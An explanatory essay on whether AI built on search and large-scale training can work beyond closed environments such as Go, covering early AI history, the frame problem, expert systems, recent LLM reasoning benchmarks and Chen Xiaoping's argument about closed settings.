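# Can AI built on search and large-scale training work outside closed environments?

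## What does it mean to say that AI works only in closed environments?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Most AI programs have worked in one of two ways. Some search through an explicit description of a problem until they find an answer. Others start out able to do almost nothing, and engineers train them with examples or rewards until they can perform a task. Both kinds have beaten champions at board games, but critics argue that neither will do as well in ordinary life, because both need people to define the problem beforehand.

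The board game Go is a closed environment, and a household is an open one. A Go board has 361 points, each of which is empty or holds a black or white stone. The rules determine which moves are legal, and a count at the end determines who won. Nothing off the board matters. Running a household includes cooking, paying bills and getting a sick child to a doctor, and nobody could list in advance everything that may matter next month, which could include a rent increase, a blocked drain or a grandmother coming to stay. There is also no final score. One member of the family may think the week went well because everyone ate on time, while another thinks it went badly because nobody talked.

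A closed environment is a setting, such as Go, whose relevant factors, rules and measure of success people can fix in advance. A closed environment can still be very large. Go has far too many positions for any machine to list, and the video game StarCraft II has many more possible choices at each moment than Go does. Yet Luger (2025), in *Current AI*, reports that AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached StarCraft II's Grandmaster rank in 2019. People can also close a domain, which means changing a setting, or its description, until it becomes a closed environment. For example, a family closes a small part of its housekeeping when it gives every tin a barcode and a fixed shelf, and a simple program can then write the shopping list.

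Chen Xiaoping, who heads the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, has turned the idea into an explicit criterion and named the two methods. The brute-force method (强力法) solves a problem by search or inference over an explicit model of it. The training method (训练法) fits an artificial neural network to data or rewards until the network performs a task. Chen is not opposed to AI, and in *大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新* (2024) he looks at how large models could help manufacturers innovate.

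### How a search program chooses a move

A search program needs a way to represent positions, a list of the legal moves and a way to score positions, all of which its programmer supplies. It generates every position reachable in one legal move, scores each one and chooses the move that leads to the best. Stronger programs look several moves ahead, assuming the opponent will pick the most damaging reply, and score the positions at the end of each sequence of moves.

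Luger uses tic-tac-toe to show how programmers can shorten a search. X has nine first moves, O has eight replies to each, and so on, so the players can fill the board in 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1, or 362,880, orders. A computer can go through them all, but chess and Go have too many possibilities for that, so programmers supply shortcuts. In tic-tac-toe, symmetry leaves only three distinct first moves: a corner, the middle of a side and the centre. A rule of thumb then counts the winning lines through each. A side square lies on two, a corner on three and the centre on four, so the program takes the centre and never examines games that begin with the other two. Luger estimates that this step eliminates two thirds of the possibilities.

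The brute-force method also covers programs that reason from rules. Another of Luger's examples is a program that uses four rules to diagnose car trouble. Under one rule, if the engine does not turn over and the lights do come on, the problem is the starter motor. The program takes a possible diagnosis, finds a rule that leads to it and checks the rule's conditions, asking the driver for any facts it lacks. Suppose the driver has left an automatic car in drive. The engine won't turn over and the lights work, so the program diagnoses a faulty starter motor, though the motor is fine. Every step of the inference is correct, but the program's model of the car doesn't include the gear lever.

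### How engineers train a network

With the training method nobody writes such rules down. An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight. A unit multiplies every input by the matching weight and adds up the results. For a unit with two inputs, Luger gives the sum as

net = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + (bias)w₃

where the bias is an extra input, often a constant. A threshold function turns the sum into the unit's output, which goes on to other units. Take inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.4 and −0.2, and a bias of 1 with a weight of 0.1. The sum is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, and if the threshold is 0.3, the unit switches on.

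The training procedure compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Backpropagation is the standard way to do this in networks with many layers. The procedure repeats over a great many examples. Engineers then test the network on examples held back from training, since too much training can leave a network able to recognise little beyond its training data. If the results are good, they usually freeze the weights and put the network to use. From then on, the network handles new cases with the same weights, whatever happens in the world.

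A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Engineers usually then train the model further. Reinforcement learning works without right answers to copy. The program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards and less likely to repeat those that bring penalties. DeepMind used this method to train AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go, played 29 million games against itself over 40 days, and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo. It also searched, using the trained network to choose which moves to examine, so one program can combine search and training.

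### What critics say both methods take for granted

Critics say that people have done the same four things for the car program and for AlphaGo Zero before either starts work, even though the two look nothing alike.

- People state the problem. Somebody decided that the job was to find a fault or to win at Go. Luger writes that most traditional AI programs operate in a domain which their designers have already interpreted, and this leaves little room for goals or contexts to shift along the way.
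- People choose how to represent it. Whatever the programmer's symbols leave out, such as the gear lever, plays no part in the answer. Networks loosen this condition because they pick out many patterns on their own, but engineers still choose the inputs: whole words or syllables for speech, for example.
- People fix the measure of success. Go comes with one. Elsewhere somebody has to label the examples or decide what earns a reward.
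- People expect future cases to resemble known ones. A search program needs its rules to go on holding. A network depends on its training distribution, the range and frequency of cases from which its examples came. The resemblance can be loose. Luger describes a Google robot that trained in a building of 23 by 18 metres and then found its way around a floor of 134 by 93 metres, although the job in both places was to get from point to point without hitting anything.

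LLMs fit this list badly. A model can turn an angry note to a landlord into a polite letter, even though no engineer set it that problem. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains the design with the phrase "big data, small task". The data run to trillions of pieces of text, and the task is only to predict the next word. Older systems had one specific job, such as recognising faces, and an architecture to suit it. So people still fix an LLM's training objective in advance, but not the list of uses.

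A critic can answer that the user now closes the environment, by stating the problem in the prompt and judging the output. Hannas and colleagues come close to this view. They think that LLMs may be good enough where a person can assess the output, as with cover letters and travel itineraries, and that this is a long way from general AI. But if an environment counts as closed whenever a person sets the task and checks the result, then hardly any tool has ever worked outside one, and the thesis loses most of its interest. To be a substantial claim about LLMs, the thesis has to mean that they fail when nobody is there to set up the task and check the work.

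### Three different claims

"AI works only in closed environments" can mean that current systems are narrow, that scaling alone will not make them general, or that no computer could be general. Scaling here means increasing model size, training data and computation while keeping the basic method. A system is general if it is competent at many kinds of task, including tasks it was not built or trained for. A machine that is general at a human level is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

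An open-ended system also keeps producing results that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Researchers have defined this idea formally. A machine that could do every known household chore but never came up with a new one would not be open-ended. According to Hannas and colleagues, Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, holds that a general AI must handle unlimited tasks, including ones nobody defined beforehand, and must also generate its own.

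The claim that current AI systems are narrow describes them at a particular time. Li Wu, who directs a state laboratory of cognitive neuroscience at Beijing Normal University, calls today's neural networks "relatively specialized". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that in early 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, found that AI systems planned poorly over long stretches, could not learn continuously, lacked human-like episodic memory and reasoned badly about causes. Lists like this go out of date quickly, and a model's failure on a test is weak evidence of how its successor will do. Even a system with all these gaps can be fairly broad, since an LLM can summarise, translate and write code.

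Researchers disagree most about whether scaling alone will be enough. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects scale to solve some of the faults of LLMs, and credits the intuition to his former student Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist. He thinks a model that can predict the next symbol is already reasoning. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues more broadly for methods that improve with more computation. Hannas and colleagues accept that results improved from GPT-2 to GPT-4, including on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states, where GPT-3.5 had shown deficits. They object that LLMs kept making false statements as they grew, and that no theory explains why reasoning should emerge from next-word prediction. But the lack of a theory is not evidence that reasoning won't emerge. Their evidence on false statements is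 real, but it only covers models up to 2024.

The Chinese scientists they quote disagree about how far scaling can go. Zhu says that enlarging existing models cannot achieve general AI, and compares China's work on LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Li agrees that adding parameters won't produce true intelligence. Tang Jie, the founder of the LLM company Zhipu, thinks that scaling "still has a long way to go" but doesn't guarantee general AI. To reach that, he wants models "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also expects scaling to keep working, and adds that systems must take in information from several senses in real time.

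It is harder to say how common such doubts are in China. The CSET team chose statements by leading scientists, some of whom, including Zhu, run programmes based on an alternative to LLMs. The team also picked 24 of the 63 papers it reviewed as examples of Chinese research on the weaknesses of LLMs. Several of the 24 are about better prompting or more efficient fine-tuning, which researchers who believe in LLMs would also work on.

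AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, 20% were students and 53% were in North America. Of the respondents, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) interpreted this as most academics in the field supporting Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that larger LLMs alone would never reach the human level.

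That reading goes a bit beyond the data. Respondents chose which chapters of the study to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning, 31% those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body), and 36% those in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people, who answered by early 2025. The doubters may not be rejecting both methods, either. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Symbolic techniques are the tools of the brute-force method, so many of these respondents seem to want the old method back alongside the new one.

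The heads of AI companies have been more optimistic. Fortune quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and adds that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing. But if AGI arrived that soon because somebody found a new technique, those who doubt that scaling alone is enough would still be right.

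The strongest claim is that no computer could be general. Zhu, Tang and Huang can't hold it, since they are looking for other routes to general AI. The Dartmouth proposal of 1956 assumed the opposite, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Luger cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, author of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), among the critics who suggested that general intelligence needs the sensation, emotion and experience of a living creature. Luger himself concludes more cautiously that if intelligence depends on having a body and a place among other people, a more general intelligence will need "a very different machine" from contemporary computers. That would rule out present hardware but not every machine. The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's report starts from much the same premise, that intelligence comes from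 the coupling of a body with a real environment, but concludes that there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building agents that perform at a human level or beyond.

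## Why did early AI programs fail outside small artificial worlds?

By 1972 AI programs could play a fair game of chess, solve puzzles and answer questions about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. They did much worse on less tidy problems. Speech recognition worked only for a very small vocabulary, and years of spending on machine translation had produced little of use. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who did not work in AI, for his view of the field, and published it with comments by four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill wrote that one general cause of the disappointments was researchers' failure to account for the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets bigger.

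### How chess programs coped with too many moves

A chess player has about 35 legal moves at a typical turn, and a game might last 80 turns, counting both sides. That makes 35⁸⁰ (roughly 10¹²³) possible games. Go has about 250 moves a turn and 150 turns, or 250¹⁵⁰ (roughly 10³⁶⁰) possible games. Claude Shannon, who worked out in 1950 how a computer might play chess, put the number of chess games at 10¹²⁰ or more. He calculated that a computer running at one megahertz would need 10⁹⁰ years to follow them all (Martin and Williams, 2025, *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*). Faster machines barely help, because each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the work by 35. A computer 1,225 times as fast can search only two moves further in the same time.

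Shannon's program would therefore stop after a few moves and score the positions it had reached with an evaluation function. A crude function might count nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn, then subtract the opponent's total. Pruning reduces the number of moves to examine. A program that looks eight moves ahead and keeps only the five most promising moves at each turn scores 5⁸ positions, about 390,000. Without pruning, it would score 35⁸, more than two trillion.

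Pruning may throw away the winning move, but some pruning is safe. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then sees that another move loses its queen to one particular reply. It can drop the second move without looking at the other replies.

In 1972 the best chess programs still played only like experienced club amateurs, and Lighthill credited even that to the people who had written their evaluation functions. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed about where the difficulty lay. He pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that programs usually went wrong by failing to examine the right line of play, not by misjudging the final position.

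IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It combined an evaluation function with pruning and great speed, but Martin and Williams stress that it also stored 700,000 past games by grandmasters. When a position from one of those games came up, Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often played there and won with. Sometimes it played such a move without searching. The same approach worked less well for Go, where nobody managed to write a good enough evaluation function. Programs beat the best Go players only after engineers had trained networks to pick and score moves.

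### What SHRDLU could do with blocks

The most impressive program of the early 1970s was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT. A user typed commands and questions in ordinary English about blocks on a table that existed only inside the computer. SHRDLU stacked and moved the blocks, queried any command that was impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about where things were and where they had been.

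An early AI program could interpret ambiguous commands when it had a complete description of its small world. "Put the pyramid on the block in the box" can mean moving a pyramid that is already on the block into the box, or putting the pyramid on a block that is already in the box. With a full list of where everything is, the program can check which reading fits. "Put the shopping away" is harder because it depends on knowing that frozen peas thaw, that bleach shouldn't go next to the bread, and that the biscuits need to be hidden because they are a surprise for Saturday.

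Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis but doubted that its method would work in a larger world. It had taken a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold even a slow conversation about blocks. In a larger world, the program would have more facts to search and many more ways to combine them. Twenty facts form 1,140 groups of three, while 2,000 facts form more than 1.3 billion.

McCarthy disagreed with Lighthill about the main cause. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had heuristics, or rules of thumb, to reduce it. The greater difficulty was representing knowledge of the world in a program at all. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft, built by conventional engineering, which regulators were convinced would fail less than once in ten million times. McCarthy replied that this system had radio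 signals to fix the aircraft's position and a straight, clear runway, and that it would need AI to land on a dirt strip with potholes and cows. The system could work without AI because engineers had closed its domain in advance.

His reply did little to help AI in Britain, where the academic establishment, including the research council, lost confidence in the field for almost a decade.

### Facts that nobody thinks of stating

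McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had already described one part of the representation problem in 1969. They called it the frame problem, which is how a program can work out what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a woman carries a mug of tea from the kitchen to her desk. A program that reasons by logic has a rule that the mug is then on the desk. From that rule alone, it can't infer that the front door is still locked or that the walls are still white. Its programmer can add a rule that carrying mugs doesn't unlock doors, and another about walls. But with 100 actions and 1,000 facts there are 100,000 pairings, and most of them need a rule that the action doesn't change the fact.

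Logicians later found compact ways of writing "nothing else changes". But something else did change, because the tea moved too. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) distinguishes the frame problem from this difficulty, the ramification problem, which concerns an action's indirect effects.

Philosophers were more interested in how anyone picks out the few facts that matter without going through all the others. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces this broader version of the frame problem to Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, who thought it a deep barrier to general cognition. Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is in a room, on a trolley that also holds a bomb. One robot pulls the trolley out without working out that the bomb will come with it. When the bomb goes off, an improved model is still proving that moving the trolley won't change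 the colour of the walls.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. Switching on a kettle boils the water only if the kettle has water in it and is plugged in, the fuse is sound, and there is no power cut. Someone listing these conditions could keep adding more and never be sure the list was complete.

Programmers often handled such gaps with the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out in 1978. A program that makes this assumption treats anything it can't prove from its database as false. This is sensible for a railway timetable, because if no train is listed at 3.10, there isn't one. But suppose a dinner host keeps a list of guests' allergies and has written nothing next to Anna's name. She may have no allergies, or nobody may have asked her. A program making this assumption will conclude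 that she has none and serve her peanut sauce. The assumption is safe only if somebody has made sure that the list is complete, and few household lists are complete.

### Dreyfus, expert systems and Cyc

People cope with all this every day, but Hubert Dreyfus argued that they couldn't simply write down what they know. He spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and wrote a report comparing AI to alchemy. Newspapers later claimed he had said that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Martin and Williams found only the true statement in his report that one program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus accepted that a computer can in principle solve any problem if the data and the rules are explicit.

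Dreyfus objected that much of what people know isn't in that form. Chess books tell beginners to put rooks on open files, but as Shannon had noticed, such advice holds only "other things being equal". An expert sees when they aren't. A programmer can write another rule for the exceptions, but that rule will have exceptions of its own. Everyday advice has the same problem. "Let a sleeping child sleep" is good advice until the smoke alarm goes off or the child needs medicine. Dreyfus thought that experts learn to recognize exceptions through thousands of hours of practice and couldn't put this skill into words if they tried. He offered this as the best explanation of why AI kept having early successes and then getting stuck, not as proof that it would stay stuck.

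In the early 1980s companies acted on the opposite view and paid for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists in one field. Some worked well. Dendral, begun in the 1960s, worked out the possible structures of a chemical from laboratory measurements. Luger describes a rule-based controller that let a NASA spacecraft cope with blocked valves and failed thrusters. An engineer could also read the rules and replace a bad one.

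Outside their field, though, expert systems were brittle, meaning they could produce nonsense when a problem went slightly beyond their rules, without warning the user. The car-fault program from the previous section would diagnose a bicycle with a faulty starter motor, because the engine doesn't turn over and the lights come on.

The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, but brittleness may not have been the main reason. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the systems needed specialised hardware and couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is a better test of whether people can write common sense down. By 2017 his team had assembled 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, an average of about 2,000 rules a day. In 2021 IEEE Spectrum judged that Cyc was still nowhere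 near general intelligence. Another 25 million rules might have been enough, but few ideas in computing are tried for as long as Cyc was.

### The reply from machine learning

Defenders of machine learning accept most of this history but say that it counts against hand-coded knowledge, not learning. Lighthill had thought that recognising handwriting was completely out of reach. After joining Bell Laboratories in 1988, Yann LeCun worked there with Yoshua Bengio on reading characters using neural networks, which did not need anyone to define the shape of a 7. American banks soon adopted the technique for processing cheques.

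Deep Blue's library of old games supports the same reply. Grandmasters may be unable to say how they spot a good move, but a record of their games shows which moves they chose. Martin and Williams think Dreyfus overlooked this way for a machine to use human skill without anyone first turning it into rules. They see a resemblance to LLMs, which learn from text that people wrote for other purposes.

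The reply leaves out that learning had been around since the 1950s and had also disappointed people for decades. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron, told The New York Times in 1958 that it would be the first device to think like a human brain. By the 1990s neural networks were as unfashionable as hand-written rules. They recovered once there was enough computing power and data, which fits the argument of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". Reading cheques is also a closed task, with ten digits and a right answer. Success at it shows that training can replace hand-written rules, but gives no reason to expect that a trained network will notice the peanut sauce.

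### What LLMs get right, and what they still miss

LLMs give better evidence on that point. They understand loosely worded requests on almost any subject, whereas SHRDLU could only talk about its table, and no programmer has to tell them that kettles need water. They can also keep track of blocks fairly well. When Wu and Liu asked GPT-4o about short sequences of block-stacking actions, it answered between 89% and 97% of the questions correctly, depending on the question type. When they had it update its description of the blocks after each action, it answered all of them correctly.

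On harder tests, the same researchers found errors that closely match the old problems. Models changed the state of objects nobody had touched, left out the fact that lifting one block leaves the block underneath clear, and invented preconditions. The models were from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

In February 2026 a new example spread across social media. A man wants to wash his car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should he walk or drive? The four chatbots in the original post all told him to walk, although the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) recounts that people discussing the example online brought up the frame problem.

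A model that answers "drive" may still have missed the point, because it may just tend to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote questions in pairs that differ by one fact. If the man is only buying a gift card at the car wash, he can walk. The score is

S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often the model chooses the demanding option, such as driving, when the hidden condition applies, and p(R) is how often it does so when the condition doesn't apply. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0.

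On 100 pairs, ten models available in July 2026 scored between 0.41 and 0.88. People scored 0.87, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher. The human score is slightly inflated because the same people's answers determined which pairs went into the test. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but 18% of the time it acted on conditions that didn't apply.

The better LLMs now handle most unstated preconditions of this sort, which is more than any set of hand-written rules achieved. They do worst when some object has to be at the destination. When the errand was to get new tyres fitted to a car at a shop across the street, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. The right answer is to drive at every distance, yet all seven leaned further towards walking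 as the distance shrank, just as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car only shifted them towards driving by roughly the same amount at each distance.

Models score lower when they have to act. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks in which the user leaves out a requirement, for example about privacy, that the model could discover by looking around. The best model passed 48.3%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter both work for Labelbox, which sells data for training AI, so they have some interest in finding gaps in what models can do.

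Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 questions that hid impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came top in the test with pairs, did so 14.4% of the time. Part of the gap between DeepSeek's two results must come from how the tests work. Li and colleagues offered two options, one of them right, while Wu and colleagues gave credit only if the model spotted the impossibility and refused to go on. Wu and colleagues also selected questions that had already caught out a strong model, so their figures don't show how often LLMs fail in everyday use.

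Models that had noticed the problem but gone along with the plan anyway could often supply the missing fact when asked about it separately from the task. Adding more facts, as Cyc's builders did, wouldn't help with that. The failure looks more like the one that worried Dennett and Fodor, in which a system has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it when it matters.

It is not clear how easy this is to fix. Wu and colleagues report that better prompts close much of the gap, but every question in their test contains a trap, so a prompt that made a model suspicious of everything would also seem to close it. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models, and the model got reliably better at telling when a condition applied in only one of the 12 combinations. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it more likely to act on conditions that weren't there.

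## What conditions must a setting meet for search and training to work reliably?

An LLM that usually remembers to take the car to the car wash is of little use to a factory manager, who needs to know beforehand that the system won't make mistakes about her machines. Chen, the roboticist who named the brute-force and training methods, has tried to say when anyone can know this. In *Artificial Intelligence: Applicability, risk analysis, and innovation mode upgrading* (2021), an article in the Chinese journal *Science and Society*, he argues that existing AI techniques apply only in closed settings, and that the impressive abilities of AI programs therefore don't come entirely from learning on their own. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but people had set up the problem for it, including the list of 362 possible moves (one for each point on the board, plus passing).

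### What each method needs

In his 2024 article on manufacturing, Chen goes into more detail. The brute-force method needs a language in which every statement has one exact meaning, and enough knowledge in that language to settle every question anyone can ask in it. If c stands for the conditions a user reports and g for the goal, the program must always be able to work out whether

c ⊃ g

holds, which means that if c is true, g is true. Its conclusions must also be true of the real place. A railway timetable comes close to meeting these conditions. Given a date and a station, a program can settle whether a train leaves at 3.10. It can't settle whether there is a good train in the afternoon, because one passenger wants a seat and another wants to be home by five.

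The training method needs enough data, and Chen holds that nobody can collect enough in a setting that isn't closed. The amount needed depends on how well the system must perform, and Chen sets the strictest possible standard. He treats an LLM as software and applies a rule from computer science that a program is logically reliable at a task only if it is always correct, meaning that true inputs never lead to false outputs. The car-fault program met this standard but still wrongly diagnosed a faulty starter motor, because one of the rules it started from was false for a car left in drive.

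For practical purposes he asks for slightly less. He writes that specialised industries often want answers to be at least 99.9% accurate, and that today's LLMs can't manage this because they introduce errors of their own. But a system could introduce errors and still easily meet that standard, if it did so in only one of every 10,000 answers. Engineers can also test for this. If a system gets 3,000 test cases right in a row, they can be 95% confident that it errs less than once in a thousand, as long as the test cases resemble those it will handle in use. That condition is easier to meet in a closed setting. A factory that bakes the same forty kinds of biscuit every week can collect suitable cases, while an advice line that takes calls from anyone about anything can't be sure that it has.

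### How AlphaGo Zero managed without knowing its opponent

Chen calls AlphaGo Zero the first successful example of closing a domain. He starts from the standard formula in decision-theoretic planning, a branch of the brute-force method, for the value of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

R is the immediate reward. V(s′) is the value of a possible next state s′, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching it, and the sum runs over all states. The factor γ can make later rewards count for less.

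Suppose Black is considering a move in Go to which White has two sensible replies, one that leaves Black with a 0.3 chance of winning and one that leaves Black with a 0.9 chance. Nobody earns a reward until the game ends, so R is 0, and γ can be 1. A strong opponent might find the better reply for White 80% of the time, which makes Black's move worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. A beginner might find it only 30% of the time, which makes the move worth 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.72. The program doesn't know which opponent it is playing, so it can't fill in T. According to Chen, this is why Go wasn't a closed problem.

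AlphaGo Zero uses a different formula:

Q(s, a) = Σ V(s′) / N(s, a)

For each move in its games against itself, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that tried move a from position s. The sum is of the network's estimates, learned through self-play, of the chance of winning from the positions those simulations reached. The formula contains no probabilities for the opponent's replies. Chen concludes that the new definition closed the problem, since an average win rate doesn't depend on the opponent.

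AlphaGo Zero needs no information about its actual opponent, but only because it assumes an opponent who plays as it does. Suppose ten simulations try Black's move, and that eight continue with White's better reply and two with the worse one. The average is (8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.42, the same as the value against the strong opponent. The shares 8/10 and 2/10 take the place of T in this calculation.

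"Closing" only loosely describes what DeepMind did, because Go already had a fixed board, fixed rules and a fixed measure of success. Chess programs since Shannon's had also handled unknown opponents without probabilities, by assuming the most damaging reply, so the uncertainty came from the planning formula and not from the game. Chen does count a change of description as closing, and DeepMind changed the description of a decision. But it didn't have to change Go itself, whereas a factory owner would have to change the factory.

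AlphaGo Zero also falls short of his standard of reliability. It played better than any program before it, but it can't prove that the move it chooses is the best one, so nobody can say that it is always correct at Go. The closed environment helped by providing unlimited practice. Because the rules determine the result of every move, the program could play 29 million games against itself and record the correct winner of each without anyone labelling them. A program can't practise this way in a real household, because nobody can repeat the same week millions of times and compare the results.

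### Why Chen thinks more text won't be enough

Chen argues that text is different because natural language isn't closed. His argument starts with a theory of how LLMs choose words. In his example, 60% of the sentences in the training text are "I want to go online, please start the browser" and 40% are "I want to listen to songs, please start the speaker". After "please start" alone, a model trained on this text should favour "browser". But if "songs" came earlier, the model will choose "speaker", because that was always the next word in the training text.

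The theory has three axioms. Each word in the context has an association with each possible next word, which is a number between 0 and 1. If every word in the context is at least as strongly associated with "speaker" as with "browser", so is the context as a whole. And the model produces whichever word has the strongest association with the context. (ChatGPT, he notes, needs a different third axiom.)

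Such a model can answer any question because some word always has the highest number, but none of the axioms concerns whether the answer is true. Always answering suits a chat, which would soon end if one side kept failing to reply, but in a factory, giving no answer is usually better than giving a wrong one.

Chen uses the same theory to explain why LLMs are so easy to use. People have to learn a programming language to use ordinary software because they and the machine must use each term with exactly the same meaning. With an LLM, they only have to put the same words together, so a conversation can continue even when two people understand the same reply differently.

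He then argues that more training can't produce logical ability because language isn't closed. Nobody can list everything that "clean" or "finished" might mean in next month's conversations, so no amount of text is sufficient. He also lists seven differences between what LLMs do and logical inference. For instance, logic applies a few general rules, written by people, to statements about the world, while LLMs apply a huge number of specific rules, extracted from data, to pieces of text. He infers that the difference is one of kind, which more data can't remove.

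But nobody could collect every Go position either. AlphaGo Zero's 29 million training games were a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, and it still chose good moves in positions it had never seen. A limited number of examples can be enough if the unseen cases follow the same patterns. Experiments are needed to find out how far language follows such patterns and how many of them a network can learn, because the fact that language has no fixed limits doesn't settle either question.

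The seven differences don't settle whether an LLM can do what a logic program does. Most of them concern how the two kinds of system work, and Chen agrees with Alan Turing that a machine can work on different principles from a human mind and still perform similarly. The same might be true of an LLM and a logic program. Chen's theory also covers only the first stage of training and the effect of prompts. He says that fine-tuning, the further training that turned a basic model into ChatGPT, is still a black box, so the theory can't show what further training will never achieve.

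In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that models with more parameters could be less reliable than smaller ones and more likely to give wrong answers. This counts against expecting scale alone to remove errors, though the study only covers models up to 2024.

### Counting, toys and chickens

Chen also describes chatbots failing at questions that look trivial. In August 2023 the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to count the 27 negation signs he had put in front of the letter p. It answered 28. Pairs of negations cancel, so this error changes the meaning from "not p" to "p". In July 2024 researchers at Google and elsewhere confirmed that LLMs had trouble counting, and said this would be hard to fix within the transformer, the type of network most LLMs use.

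In February 2023 Qin and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many 6-yuan toys a child could buy with 21 yuan in savings and another 15 yuan. ChatGPT answered five. It then explained that 21 + 15 = 36 and 36 / 6 = 6, so the child could buy six, but it didn't correct its first answer. Chen concludes that an LLM's explanation of an answer may not describe how the model reached it.

Arkoudas also gave GPT-4 the numbers 2, 8, 6, 32, 22, 44, 28, 12, 18, 10 and 14, and asked how many subsets of them add up to 37. There are none, because all the numbers are even and 37 is odd. A correct subset must use only numbers from the list and add up to the target, but on questions like this, GPT-4's answers met only one of these conditions. Chen thinks LLMs can't check several conditions together. He adds that GPT-4 didn't detect this limitation, or it would have declined to answer.

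He matches the three failures to three axioms, in which K stands for "the system knows that" and ¬ for "not":

Kp ⊃ p

Kp ⊃ KKp

¬Kp ⊃ K¬Kp

The axioms require that whatever the system knows is true, that it knows what it knows, and that it knows what it doesn't know. In this argument, an LLM counts as knowing whatever it answers, so a single wrong answer breaks the first axiom. People break the axioms too. A man who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is wrong, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know the capital. One failure shows that a model falls short of the ideal, but not how often it does.

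In another example, from June 2024, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked an LLM for the minimum number of crossings a farmer needs to take two chickens over a river in a boat that holds one person and two animals. The LLM answered at least five, but one is enough. Chen blames the wording, which never states that a farmer is a person or that chickens are animals. He puts the error rate on such questions at 80% or more, but doesn't say how many of them Gowers asked. Alternatively, the model may have repeated the pattern of the well-known versions of this puzzle, in which the farmer has to go back and forth.

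A team at Fudan University wrote questions with undefined terms, missing conditions or contradictions, and LLMs got only 24.3% of them right.

All these models are now old, and the questions are poor tests of newer ones, which may have trained on the published answers. Many LLM products can now also write and run a short program. A program can count 27 signs, and Arkoudas's numbers have only 2¹¹, or 2,048, subsets to check. An LLM with this tool doesn't have to be good at counting if it uses the tool and writes the right program. Trick questions are still a problem, as Wu and colleagues found in 2026 with their impossible plans.

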